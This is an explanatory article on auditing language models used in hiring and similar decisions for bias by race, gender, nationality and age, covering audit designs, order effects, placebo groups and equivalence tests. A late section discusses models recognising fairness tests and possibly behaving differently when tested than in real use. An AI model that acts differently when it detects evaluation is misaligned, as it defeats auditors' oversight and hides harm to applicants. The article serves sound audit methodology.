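Several audits from the second half of 2026 found little bias on average. Researchers who measure a small gap must rule out that their test was too weak to find a larger one. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), published as a preprint in July, addressed this problem. It covers three models, including one open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The audit first confirmed that the models detected real differences in candidates' quality. It then tried to provoke bias by using weaker candidates, a looser prompt and the "culture fit" language that employers use.

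Bias by race and gender was very small and stayed small under these conditions, although the open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. The "conditional" in the title refers largely to a preference for candidates who seemed more experienced, and part of that preference appeared only with a casual prompt. The race and gender result is fairly reassuring, at least for those three models, and it agrees with the audit by Vohra and Ravikiran, in which none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

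In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four open-weight models, including MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They put 400 first names on CVs for 14 Indian jobs. The names suggested white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or South Asian candidates, with 40 men's and 40 women's names for each group. The models scored the CVs from 0 to 100. Three showed no significant differences in their scores, while the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29. For example, it gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

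Whether those seven points matter depends on how an employer uses the scores. When Roy and colleagues asked Nemotron for yes-or-no decisions instead, its answers corresponded to a cut-off of about 56, so both groups of surgeons would probably have passed. If an employer ranks candidates by score, a seven-point gap could easily keep someone from getting an interview.

The same audit shows why one pair of names with very different scores is weak evidence of bias. Roy and colleagues also compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special constitutional protection, with other Indian surnames and found no significant difference overall. Yet GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened CV 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, which they associate with the protected groups, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Other pairs differed sharply in the opposite direction. Anyone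 who searches enough pairs will find some like these, even if a model favours neither group.

No published audit on the scale of Gao and colleagues' seems to cover the leading closed models released since mid-2026, so the newest evidence comes mainly from smaller tests and open-weight models. An employer using one of the latest closed models cannot assume it behaves like GPT-5.4-mini.

### What one or two points mean for 10,000 applicants

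Suppose 10,000 people apply, 5,000 from each of two groups, and a model passes half of the favoured group. If the gap is 2 percentage points, 2,500 people from the favoured group pass and 2,400 from the disfavoured group, which therefore loses 100 places. If the gap is 1 point, it loses 50. The impact ratios are 0.96 and 0.98, so neither model would fail the four-fifths rule. If the disfavoured group made up only 1,000 of the applicants, it would lose 20 places with a 2-point gap.

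These are net losses, so the number of people affected may be higher. At the rates Gao and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5, about 198 of 5,000 candidates with Black names would fail but would have passed with a white name, while another 92 would pass but would have failed with a white name. The net loss is 106 candidates, which is the 2.12-point gap. Some changes in both directions may be random.

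A gap measured in a test that passes half of applicants does not apply directly to an employer that interviews only a few. Suppose a model's scores follow a bell curve, and the model lowers one group's scores by 0.05 standard deviations. A cut-off that passes 50% of the favoured group passes 48% of the other, a gap of 2 points. A cut-off that passes 5% of the favoured group passes about 4.5% of the other. The gap shrinks to half a point, or 25 people out of 5,000, but the impact ratio falls from 0.96 to 0.90. The bias excludes fewer people at the stricter cut-off, but they are a larger share of those in the group who would otherwise have passed.

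### Averages that hide differences between occupations

Opposite biases can cancel out across jobs, as they did across companies in the 2022 field experiment. A model that favours men by 4 points for engineering jobs and women by 4 points for nursing jobs has an overall gap of zero if both kinds of job have the same number of applicants.

There is some evidence that gender bias varies by industry. Wang and Wu (2024), in *JobFair*, tested ten models and found that seven were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare. The wording of an advertisement may matter too. Sivakaminathan and Musi, cited in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), found that advertisements in male-dominated fields emphasised leadership and technical expertise, and that ChatGPT reproduced this slant when it assessed candidates. However, the 2026 paper, which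 tests models in a Japanese context, describes a preference for women as widespread, and An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored women higher both in jobs with many women and in jobs with few.

GPT-5.4-mini's result is therefore less conclusive than it looks. Changing the name changed its decision in 1,775 pairs (7.4% of the total), compared with 547 for Gemma-4-31B, which did show a race gap. The 1,775 changed decisions favored white and Black names almost equally often. They could be random variation, or the model's decisions could favor white names in some jobs and Black names in others.

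Gao and colleagues report no results by occupation, but their sample is large enough for a rough check. Dividing the 24,024 pairs into 20 occupational groups would put about 1,200 in each. If 7.4% of those pairs were discordant, a test could reliably detect a gap of about 2.2 percentage points within a group. The gap would have to be somewhat larger after allowing for reused postings and multiple tests. An employer that hires only nurses would learn more from 1,200 pairs of nursing applications than from the average over all 24,024 pairs.

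## Testing for nationality and age

An auditor can change the name on a CV and the rest will still be believable. Nationality and age are harder to test because they come with other facts, some of which an employer may have good reason to consider. A Lebanese applicant to a German company is more likely than a German applicant to have studied in Beirut, to speak German as a foreign language and to need a work permit. An applicant of 55 has usually graduated earlier, worked longer and had more time for career breaks than one of 30. An auditor who changes all these facts together can't tell which of them affected the score, but changing only one may produce a CV that doesn't make sense.

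### Separating nationality from what comes with it

Suppose an auditor tests a payroll employer's model with four versions of each application. Every version includes fluent German and the answer "yes" to a question on the application form about the right to work in Germany. The model passes these shares of them:

| | Degree from Cologne | Degree from Beirut |
|---|---|---|
| German citizen | 60% | 48% |
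| Lebanese citizen | 57% | 45% |

German citizens have an advantage of 3 percentage points, and candidates who studied in Cologne have an advantage of 12 points over those who studied in Beirut. If the auditor had only compared Germans from Cologne with Lebanese from Beirut, the gap would have been 15 points, and the auditor might have attributed all of it to nationality. Whether the employer may consider where a candidate studied is a separate legal question. Asking about permission to work on the application form is useful because both candidates can give the same answer, whereas a line about a work permit would look odd on a German citizen's CV.

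The auditor also has to choose how to signal nationality. One option is to state it explicitly. *HALF* (2025) describes a test that adds phrases such as "Arab female software engineer" to the start of anonymised CVs from a technology job site and asks models to admit or reject each candidate. This signal is hard to miss, but few applicants introduce themselves this way, so the result may not hold for ordinary applications. A line giving the candidate's citizenship is more natural, at least in Germany, where many CVs include one.

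Published tests that change only the nationality line are hard to find. *HALF* varies sex and ethnicity (Western, Arab or Asian). *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) covers 12 models and varies education and names from eight locales, but not citizenship. The most relevant evidence on nationality therefore comes from other tasks, such as immigration decisions and job interviews.

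### Separating age from experience

Age is harder still, because of simple arithmetic:

age = age at graduation + years of relevant experience + all other years

Nadia is 41 and has six years of payroll experience. If she graduated at 22, she has 13 other years to account for. Someone who graduated at the same age and went straight into payroll would have the same experience at 28. An auditor who wants to compare candidates of these two ages with equal payroll experience has to decide what the older one did in those 13 years.

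The older candidate could have graduated at 35, worked in a shop for 13 years or had a long career break. Each history gives the model information besides age, so a model that marks down the candidate with the break may be reacting to the break rather than to age. The auditor can leave those years out of the CV, but a model can still infer a gap from the remaining dates.

An auditor's best option is probably to create all three older versions and compare each with the 28-year-old. If all three lose about the same number of points, age is the most likely reason. If only the version with the break loses points, age probably isn't the reason. The woman who exposed iTutorGroup did not have this problem because the company's software rejected applicants on their birth date alone, whereas an LLM takes in the birth date together with the work history.

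### How a choice experiment works

Instead of changing one fact at a time, an auditor can vary many at once and use statistics to work out how much each one counts. In a choice experiment, the model repeatedly picks one of two candidates whose attributes the auditor has drawn at random. The usual analysis gives each attribute a weight and adds up each candidate's weights to get a total, *U*. The probability that the model picks candidate A over candidate B is then

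p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U_A − U_B)))

This is the formula that AMAS used, applied to the difference between two people. Suppose a payroll employer's model makes these choices:

| Candidate A | Candidate B | Model picks A |
|---|---|---|
| German citizen, no certificate | Lebanese citizen, no certificate | 60 times in 100 |
| Lebanese citizen, certificate | Lebanese citizen, no certificate | 80 times in 100 |

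In the first row, the odds in favour of the German candidate are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the weight of German citizenship is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41. In the second row, the odds are 4, so the certificate has a weight of about 1.39. German citizenship therefore has about 30% of the weight of a certificate in this model.

The auditor can also use the weights to predict choices they have not seen. If a Lebanese candidate with a certificate competes against a German without one, the difference is 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, and the Lebanese candidate should win about 73% of the time. If the real figure is only 60%, adding the weights does not describe the model correctly. The certificate may count for less when a Lebanese candidate has it, and the auditor needs an extra weight, called an interaction, for that combination.

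In a real experiment, the two candidates usually differ in several ways, so software finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable. The auditor assigns attributes at random, so Lebanese candidates are as likely as German ones to have a certificate, and a preference for certificates cannot be mistaken for a preference for Germans.

The same approach works with ratings. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) combined profiles of invented freelance programmers with invented projects and had Gemini 2.0 Flash rate all 172,800 combinations on a ten-point scale. Having less experience than the project required lowered a candidate's rating by 2.25 points, while having nine years instead of the required five raised it by only 0.07. A woman's name or an Arabic man's name changed the average rating by no more than 0.002 points.

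The model deducted about 0.07 points less from men with Arabic names than from men with European names for a lack of experience, and about 0.07 points more for having no track record on the platform. Both differences are tiny. The researchers did not vary age or nationality. All five work for Malt, a freelance marketplace.

Adding age to such a design would bring back the earlier problem. If the auditor draws age and experience independently, some candidates will be 25 years old with 20 years of experience. Leaving out these impossible candidates makes older candidates more experienced on average again. The auditor can still compare candidates of 30 and 50 who both have five years of experience, but then has to explain what the older one did for the other 20 years.

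### GPT models as immigration officials

The British visa tool used nationality as an input, and a choice experiment can estimate how much an LLM would use nationality in a similar role. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as American immigration officers and choose one applicant from each of 10,000 random pairs. The applicants varied in nine attributes, including education, English, occupation, job plans and country of origin. Hainmueller and Hopkins had published the same experiment with American respondents in 2015, so Mao and Zhao could compare the models with people.

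The table gives the weight of each country compared with India. An asterisk marks a difference from India that is significant at the 5% level.

| Country of origin | American respondents | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.20* | 0.46* | 0.28* |
| Poland | 0.14 | 0.33* | 0.34* |
| France | 0.10 | 0.28* | −0.07 |
| Philippines | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| Mexico | 0.03 | −0.11 | −0.25* |
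| China | −0.14 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Somalia | −0.28* | −0.18 | 0.13 |
| Sudan | −0.32* | −0.07 | 0.31* |
| Iraq | −0.63* | −0.09 | 0.36* |

Mao and Zhao write that most of the models' country weights were not significant and conclude that the models had no strong preferences about origin. The GPT-3.5 results fit this description, with three significant weights out of nine, but GPT-4 has five.

The bigger problem is that these tests compare each country only with India. The difference between Germany and Somalia for GPT-3.5 is 0.64, so it would choose a German over an otherwise identical Somali about 65% of the time. GPT-4 would choose an Iraqi over an otherwise identical Mexican equally often. These differences are five or six times as large as the standard errors for the comparisons with India, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance, even though ten countries form 45 pairs.

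Other attributes still mattered much more. For GPT-3.5, fluent English scored 2.34 higher than broken English, enough to win about 91% of otherwise equal comparisons. If applicants from one country speak worse English on average, this preference will hurt their chances far more than the name of their country does. Among the American respondents, country mattered more than fluency. The difference between Germany and Iraq was 0.83, while the difference between fluent and broken English was only 0.33.

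Comparing the size of a weight between a model and people is riskier, because all the weights grow when choices are more consistent. Mao and Zhao conclude that the models favoured doctors over janitors more strongly than people did, based on weights of 1.95 for GPT-3.5, 2.68 for GPT-4 and 0.74 for people. But the models also gave more weight to having a job contract, and relative to that weight, being a doctor counted for less with the models than with people.

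Mao and Zhao also asked the models about their preferences. Both models rated Germany and France favourably, put Poland lower because of its weaker economy, and suggested extra security checks for people from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia. Mao and Zhao take this as evidence of stereotypes about nationality.

However, the choices do not fit the interviews. Poland had a higher weight than France in both models, although the difference was negligible for GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 favored Iraqis and Sudanese over Indians. Perhaps GPT-4 treated an Iraqi's request for asylum as more credible. Mao and Zhao did not estimate interactions, so a preference for Iraqi refugees could hide a bias against Iraqis who wanted a better job. Some of the random applicants were also implausible, such as a German construction worker fleeing persecution.

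The experiment shows that country of origin could change these models' decisions when two applicants were otherwise close. It doesn't establish how a current model would treat a foreign citizen applying for a job, because both models are old and immigration law sometimes allows officials to consider nationality where an employer may not.

### Indian and British interviews

A lower average score for candidates from one country suggests bias more directly, but only if their answers were as good as those of other candidates. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) recorded practice interviews with 100 jobseekers in India and 100 in the United Kingdom and Ireland. They transcribed the recordings, removed names, places and organisations, and had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score each transcript from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

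Both models gave the Indian transcripts lower scores than the British ones for hireability, general impression and storytelling. Median scores were between 2 and 2.75 for the Indian group and between 2.75 and 3.25 for the British group. After Rao and colleagues adjusted for vocabulary, sentence length, readability and the use of hesitant or assertive words, the British transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 points higher on storytelling.

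None of these adjustments measures the quality of an answer. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 at the researchers' university, while half of the British participants were 30 or older and all spoke English as their first language. The questions covered subjects such as work experience and leadership, about which a 35-year-old usually has more to say than a 20-year-old. The speech-recognition software may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents.

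Rao and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, including the lack of scores from human recruiters, but still find the gap concerning because both groups were "randomly selected job seekers". Random selection cannot have made the groups comparable, because one came from a single university and the other from a paid online panel. The models may well have been biased against Indian ways of speaking, but this design cannot distinguish bias from a real difference in the answers.

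They also gave each of 50 Indian transcripts names suggesting different sexes, castes and regions of India, and had GPT-4o score them again. The names had no robust effect on the scores. None of the names was British, so this test does not show whether GPT-4o would score the same answers differently under an Indian name and a British one.

A better test would present each answer in both Indian and British English, with the same content. Recruiters from both countries could check that the two versions were equally good. If a model still scored the Indian version lower, quality could no longer explain the gap.

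### CVs written and rated by ChatGPT

The best-known research on age has a similar weakness. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (*Nature*, 2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan had ChatGPT write nearly 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model, in June 2024. For most CVs, they supplied a man's or a woman's name and left the rest to the model.

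When given women's names, ChatGPT invented applicants who were on average 1.6 years younger than those it invented for men's names. The women had also graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. This part of the experiment is convincing because the prompts differed only in the name. The result matters most to people who let ChatGPT fill in the details of a CV, since employers normally receive CVs with the dates already set.

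Guilbeault and colleagues then had ChatGPT score the CVs from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and age helped men more than women. Among the youngest applicants, women scored higher than men. The overall effect of age was small. With occupation and name held constant, the score rose by about 0.04 points per year of age, so 20 extra years would add less than one point.

The higher scores for older candidates may have nothing to do with age. ChatGPT wrote a new CV for each applicant, and a 50-year-old's CV will usually contain more experience than a 30-year-old's. A model that ignored age and rewarded experience would produce the same pattern. The researchers could have tested this by changing only the dates on each finished CV and scoring it again. The paper is therefore good evidence that ChatGPT associates women with youth, but weak evidence that it prefers older candidates.

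### Opinions about older workers

Asking a model directly about older workers avoids the problem of building a realistic CV. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the statement that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers than older workers, and then the same statement with the groups reversed. Each model responded to both statements 30 times in each of 12 languages. The researchers scored the answers from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement.

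They report that nine of the ten models leaned towards older workers, mostly weakly. The tenth, MiMo V2 Flash, had no significant preference. A model can lean in this test without agreeing with either statement. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged −1.47 on the statement favouring younger workers and −0.91 on the one favouring older workers. Half the difference, −0.28, counts as a lean towards older workers, although the model rejected both statements.

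Guey and colleagues describe the second result as support for older workers, but their overall scores are consistent only with disagreement. Eight of the ten models rejected both statements on average, declining to generalise about age. Gemini 3 Flash was almost exactly neutral on the statement favouring older workers, and only Llama 4 Maverick agreed with it.

Even a clear opinion would not show how a model scores applications. The statements mention only age, and developers have probably trained their models to reject sweeping claims about protected groups. A CV makes no such claim, and the graduation year is one detail among many. Nobody can convert a lean of 0.28 on a scale of agreement into points on an application, either. Mao and Zhao's interviews had the same limitation, since GPT-4 suggested extra checks for Iraqis but often chose them anyway.

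### Changing only the graduation year

The main recent test that varies age on something like a CV points in the opposite direction from the opinions in *BiasLab*. It was part of the experiment in which Bone and colleagues had ten models choose between two candidates at a time. They varied one candidate's name and also the year that candidate finished college, which made the candidate appear to be either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58 years old.

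After post-training, all ten models favoured the younger version, by 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. At the upper end, a candidate who would win half of the comparisons when given a recent graduation year would win only about 37% when given an early one. For most of the models, the age gap was larger than the gaps by race and gender.

Post-training seems to have made the age bias worse. On average, it shifted the models' choices by 3.6 points against older candidates. Eight of the ten models shifted in that direction, and Granite 4 shifted the most, from no age gap to a gap of 10 points. Bone and colleagues also tested intermediate versions of one model, Olmo 3. Its age bias grew mainly when the developers trained it on example answers, the stage that also most improved its ability to choose the better-matched candidate.

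Since the models shared this bias, applying to several employers may not help an older candidate much. Bone and colleagues counted the candidates whom at least nine of the ten models picked less than half the time. These were 20.1% of the older candidates and 14.5% of the younger ones. Most of these rejections were related to qualifications, but the difference between the two groups comes from the graduation year.

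It is less clear why the graduation year mattered. The profiles contained a name, a current job title, a degree, a college, a graduation year and a few skills, but no work history. The researchers kept the title and skills the same, but the year can change what the same title suggests about a candidate. A senior project engineer who graduated in 1999 may seem to have stalled, while one who graduated in 2019 may seem to have advanced quickly. The job description also gave the salary, and a model might infer that an older candidate would expect more. Such inferences would harm older applicants whether or not they were accurate. But if fuller work histories made the gap disappear, an employer could reduce the problem by giving the model more information.

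There is very little evidence on age bias, although the law protects age in many countries. Gao and colleagues kept age the same in every pair, so their audit of 14 models did not measure its effect. Bone and colleagues tested only models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. No published test seems to vary age on complete CVs with the leading closed models, or to separate the effect of age from that of a career break. An employer who wants to know whether one of those models marks down older applicants will probably have to test it themselves.

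## Checking that the test itself can be trusted

An employer's own test of a model can give the wrong answer in two ways. It may create a disparity unrelated to the candidates' groups, or it may miss a real one because the test is too weak or too easy for the model to recognize. Vohra and Ravikiran ran into both problems while checking a surprising claim about how question format affects bias.

### The claim that rankings reverse the bias

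*FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) tested how 14 models judged invented requests for charitable aid with medical bills, rent or education. When the models rated one request at a time from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. When the models ranked several requests side by side, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind white claimants, or about one place in every 15 rankings. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 positions behind, which could be chance, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants.

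If hiring models behaved the same way, this would explain some of the contradictions between audits, because results would differ between ratings and rankings. To test this, Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage (deciding how urgently patients needed care). They put Lukk's 40 names on 12 applications in each field, then asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four applications at a time.

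The reversal did not appear, and none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Black applicants still had a small advantage of 0.047 points in hiring ratings, about half of what Lukk had found. The 95% confidence interval, 0.002 to 0.092, barely excludes zero even before the correction. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap was 0.2 percentage points in favour of white names, which could easily be due to chance.

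Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. Black claimants again did better in ratings and Asian claimants again did worse in rankings, but neither difference was significant. Something about the aid requests, or the way Lukk combined them, may therefore produce the reversal.

### Swapping the order

The order in which the test listed candidates affected the rankings. The first-listed candidate gained 0.11 positions on average, regardless of name. That is about twice the largest effect of race or gender on the rankings, although the estimates are too imprecise to establish that it is larger. An auditor who always listed the white-named candidate first could therefore find a bias towards white names in a model that ignored race.

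Order can matter much more when a model has to pick one of two candidates. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026), 22 models chose between pairs of CVs for 70 occupations and picked the first CV 63.5% of the time. The remedy is to show every pair in both orders or to rotate the positions so that each group comes first equally often.

An auditor should also report the result for each order, because the average can mislead. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) tested models by asking whether the first of two sentences was more stereotypical than the second. Qwen3.5-9B answered "yes" almost every time, whatever the sentences said, so it identified the stereotypical sentence in 100% of pairs when that sentence came first and in 0.5% when it came second. The average of about 50% hides this pattern and makes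 the model look neutral.

Swapping the order of the candidates can even hide a real preference. Suppose a model values a man's application at 5.0 and a woman's at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature zero, the first candidate always wins, so each wins once across the two orders and the model seems to have no preference. In *Fragile preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) recommend repeating such comparisons at a higher temperature. In their version of this example, the slightly preferred option wins 62.5% of the time under moderate random variation.

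Yin and colleagues also found that three older models tended to favour the first CV when both were strong and the second when both were weak, so an auditor cannot correct for this by subtracting a fixed bonus for coming first. They chose closely matched CVs whose order affected the result, so their experiment shows how strong the effect can become but not how often it decides a real application.

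### Allowing ties

Models in Rozado's experiment picked the woman in 56.9% of the forced choices. But when they rated the same CVs one at a time, women's average advantage was negligible and not significant for any single model. A forced choice can magnify a weak preference. If a model rates 70 of 100 pairs equal, breaks 60% of those ties in favour of women and splits the other 30 pairs evenly, it picks the woman 57% of the time.

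Both results can be correct. An employer that asks a model to choose between two finalists needs to know about the 57%, while one that invites every candidate rated 7 or higher should test the ratings.

Lukk's prompt asked models to rank claimants and did not offer ties as an option. Some models tied claimants anyway, and Lukk had to count those answers as invalid. Including them reduced the penalty for Asian claimants only slightly, from 0.067 to 0.065 positions. But this does not show how the models that gave a strict order would have answered if the prompt had allowed ties. Vohra and Ravikiran did allow ties, so their study does not show whether a forced ranking would produce the reversal in hiring.

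A neutral option can hide which way a model leans. Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted answer, chose "can't answer" or its equivalent for 99.5% of the ambiguous questions in the test by Mozo Quesada and colleagues. When they asked whether a judge or a line cook spoke proper English, Jev gave 64% to the neutral answer, 36% to the judge and nothing to the cook. An auditor who recorded only the chosen answer would miss the preference for the judge.

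*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault et al., 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 declined every forced choice between two equal candidates, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. Refusing may be the right response, so auditors should report refusals separately instead of discarding them or counting them as neutral.

They also warn against using one test to choose the least biased model. They ran ten tests of occupational gender bias on ten models. The models favoured women when forced to choose whom to hire, but followed male stereotypes when describing people freely. The eight tests that could distinguish between the models agreed no better than chance on which models were most biased.

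### Hiding the comparison

When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four identical applications with names from different groups, the models tied all four every time. To get a more informative result, they mixed applications of varying quality and rotated the names, as in this simplified plan:

| Ranking | Strongest CV | Second CV | Third CV | Weakest CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
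| 2 | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| 4 | Asian | White | Black | Hispanic |

The applications in each ranking differ in more than their names, so no single ranking looks like a test of names. Over the four rankings, each group gets each CV once, so CV quality cannot explain a difference between the groups' average positions. The full design also rotated the order of the applications.

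The disadvantage is that differences in quality can mask a small bias. If a name lowers a candidate's score by 0.1 points and the CVs are one point apart, the ranking stays the same. But the same bias could decide many contests between closely matched candidates, who are often the ones near a cut-off. Lukk hid the comparison by combining different stories that had the same kind of cause, such as several people who had lost income through no fault of their own. Those requests were probably closer in merit than Vohra and Ravikiran's applications, which might be another reason for the different results.

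### Placebo groups

Placebo groups come from an arbitrary division that should not affect scores. For example, the auditor might take only white men's names, label half of them A and half B, and run the usual analysis. If the test keeps finding a gap between A and B, it would also find false gaps between real groups. Vohra and Ravikiran included placebo groups in their hidden comparisons.

One reason to check the test is that a model may choose some names more often than others within the same group. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials, although both names were meant to suggest white American men.

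A placebo would also help to interpret Lukk's most striking result. When models divided $10,000 between claimants, the average racial gap was $36 when the requests were identical and $121 when the comparison was hidden. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. But these are averages of absolute gaps, so gaps in opposite directions do not cancel out and chance alone produces a figure above zero. Suppose the difference between two claimants' sums typically varies by $1,000 for reasons unrelated to race. Chance would then produce an average gap of about $70 per model over the 120 hidden comparisons. With identical requests, most models split the money equally, so chance could contribute very little to the gap. Lukk's benchmark has no placebo groups, so it is unclear how much of the $121 reflects race.

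### Planted disparities and detection floors

An auditor who finds nothing has to show that the test could have found something. One way is to plant a disparity of known size, for example by moving every second Black-named candidate down one place in the finished rankings. The analysis should then report a penalty of about half a position. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their triage rankings:

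| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detected the two larger disparities but could not distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The penalty Lukk reported is similar in size to the smaller ones.

This agrees with the detection floor, the smallest disparity a test could reliably have found. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, the floor is about 2.8 times the standard error. The floor was 0.132 positions for the lending rankings and 0.232 for triage, both well above Lukk's 0.067, so finding no significant penalty in those fields is weak evidence against a penalty of Lukk's size.

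Planting a disparity in finished rankings tests only the analysis, which would detect the disparity even if the model had failed to recognise the names as Black or white. An auditor can check the earlier steps by telling the model in a trial run to favour one group.

### Why "not significant" does not mean "small"

In the first set of hiring rankings, Black applicants came 0.03 positions ahead of white ones, with a 95% interval from 0.15 behind to 0.20 ahead. The difference is not significant, but the interval includes a penalty of 0.067 positions, so the data do not rule out the bias that Lukk found.

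An auditor uses an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. The auditor chooses a margin in advance, then tests each direction separately to see whether the true difference could lie beyond it. If each test uses the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls inside the margin.

Vohra and Ravikiran set the margin at 0.067 positions and collected more rankings, raising the number of different sets of four applications from 150 to 750. Black applicants now came 0.008 positions ahead on average, with a 90% interval from about 0.036 behind to 0.052 ahead. Both ends of the interval are inside the margin, so the data rule out an average difference as large as Lukk's in either direction.

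A difference can also be statistically significant but still small. The 0.047-point advantage in hiring ratings was significant before correction, but its upper bound in an equivalence test was 0.084 points, just inside the equivalence margin of 0.090.

The ranking result has two weaknesses. Vohra and Ravikiran decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate, though they disclosed this and had fixed the margin beforehand. More importantly, the bound of 0.052 comes from comparing Black and white applicants, whereas Lukk's ranking penalty affected Asian claimants, so the larger sample does not rule out such a penalty for Asian applicants in hiring.

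The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin chosen. Guey and colleagues compared the average direction of bias in American and Chinese models on a scale from −1 to 1. The two groups counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.1 but not 0.08. An auditor should therefore base the margin on how many candidates a disparity would affect, and publish the interval so that readers can apply their own margin.

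### How a difference of −0.32 vanished

A test can pass all these checks and still compare the wrong applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, one version seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 standard deviations, about eight times their advantage of 0.04 under the original wording. This happened because Black names had accidentally been put on weaker applications.

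As a simplified example, suppose the names on a list of 40 follow a repeating order of white, Black, Hispanic, Asian. The auditor goes through 12 applications repeatedly, giving each one the next name and returning to the top of the list after name 40. The first application gets names 1, 13, 25 and 37, all white. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, it never gets a name from another group, however long the auditor continues.

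Vohra and Ravikiran then compared how the new wording changed the ratings of Black and white names on the same applications, and the difference shrank from −0.32 to −0.01. When they reassigned the names so that every application had the same number from each group, the difference was +0.01. An auditor can catch uneven assignment early by counting how often each group appears with each application.

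### When models recognise the test

A finding of no bias is weaker evidence if the model treats tests differently from real applications. Vohra and Ravikiran showed the models their own earlier requests in a new session and asked what the requests were for. The table gives the share of these requests that the models called fairness or bias tests.

| Request | Multiple-choice question | Models' own words |
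|---|---|---|
| Identical applications, names from different racial groups | 100% | 89% |
| Identical applications, different hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 89% |
| Varied applications, names from different racial groups | 70% | 2% |
| Varied applications, placebo groups | 74% | 5% |
| One application | 50% | 0% |

The models almost always recognised the obvious tests. For the hidden ones, measured recognition depended on how the question was asked. The multiple-choice version listed "a test of fairness or demographic bias" as an option, and models chose it even more often for the placebo groups, which contained no racial comparison. This suggests the option itself prompted many of the answers. Answers in the models' own words may understate recognition, though, because a model can notice something without mentioning it and because a simple keyword rule classified the answers.

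Asking the same question in several ways makes the result depend less on any one wording. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 20 differently worded questions about whether a conversation comes from a test or real use, and averages the answers.

A model that recognises a test is not necessarily hiding its bias. Lukk suspected something similar to hiding because most models split money equally between identical requests with different racial names, but rarely did so when the causes of need differed. However, the cause of someone's need is a plausible reason to treat them differently. Vohra and Ravikiran also varied hobbies, which are not a plausible reason, and their models tied otherwise identical applications every time, whether the difference was race or a hobby. The models may therefore have simply given equal applications equal ranks. The study cannot show which explanation is right, because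 the identical applications were also the ones the models recognised as tests.

Some evidence from other tasks suggests that a hint about fairness can change behaviour. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. The agents gave higher marks to answers labelled with more capable models. An instruction to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Lukk also cites *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) as evidence that models give more socially desirable answers about gender when a prompt resembles a test.

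Finding no bias in an obvious side-by-side test is therefore weak evidence that the model is unbiased in ordinary use. Tests that show the model one application at a time, like the one by Gao and colleagues, are less prone to this problem, since no model described such a request, unprompted, as a fairness test.

### Judging a published audit

Vohra and Ravikiran's result has limits that apply to many audits. Names were the only signal of race and gender, so the study does not cover bias triggered by dialect, photographs or explicit statements. It used only twelve applications per field, all synthetic, and four of the five models ran with reasoning turned off. The study is good evidence against a large, general reversal between ratings and rankings, but it does not show that any hiring system is fair.

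A reader can judge any published audit by asking:

- Did the auditor use the employer's format and settings, including any reasoning?
- Did every group appear with the same applications and equally often in each position?
- Could the model declare a tie or refuse, and does the audit report how often it did?
- Did placebo groups show no gap, and did the analysis recover a planted disparity?
- If the audit found no bias, what was its detection floor, and how many candidates could a smaller bias affect?
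- If it calls a difference negligible, did the auditor choose the margin before seeing the data?
- Would the model have recognised the request as a test, and how did the auditor check?

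## How group membership shows in anonymised applications

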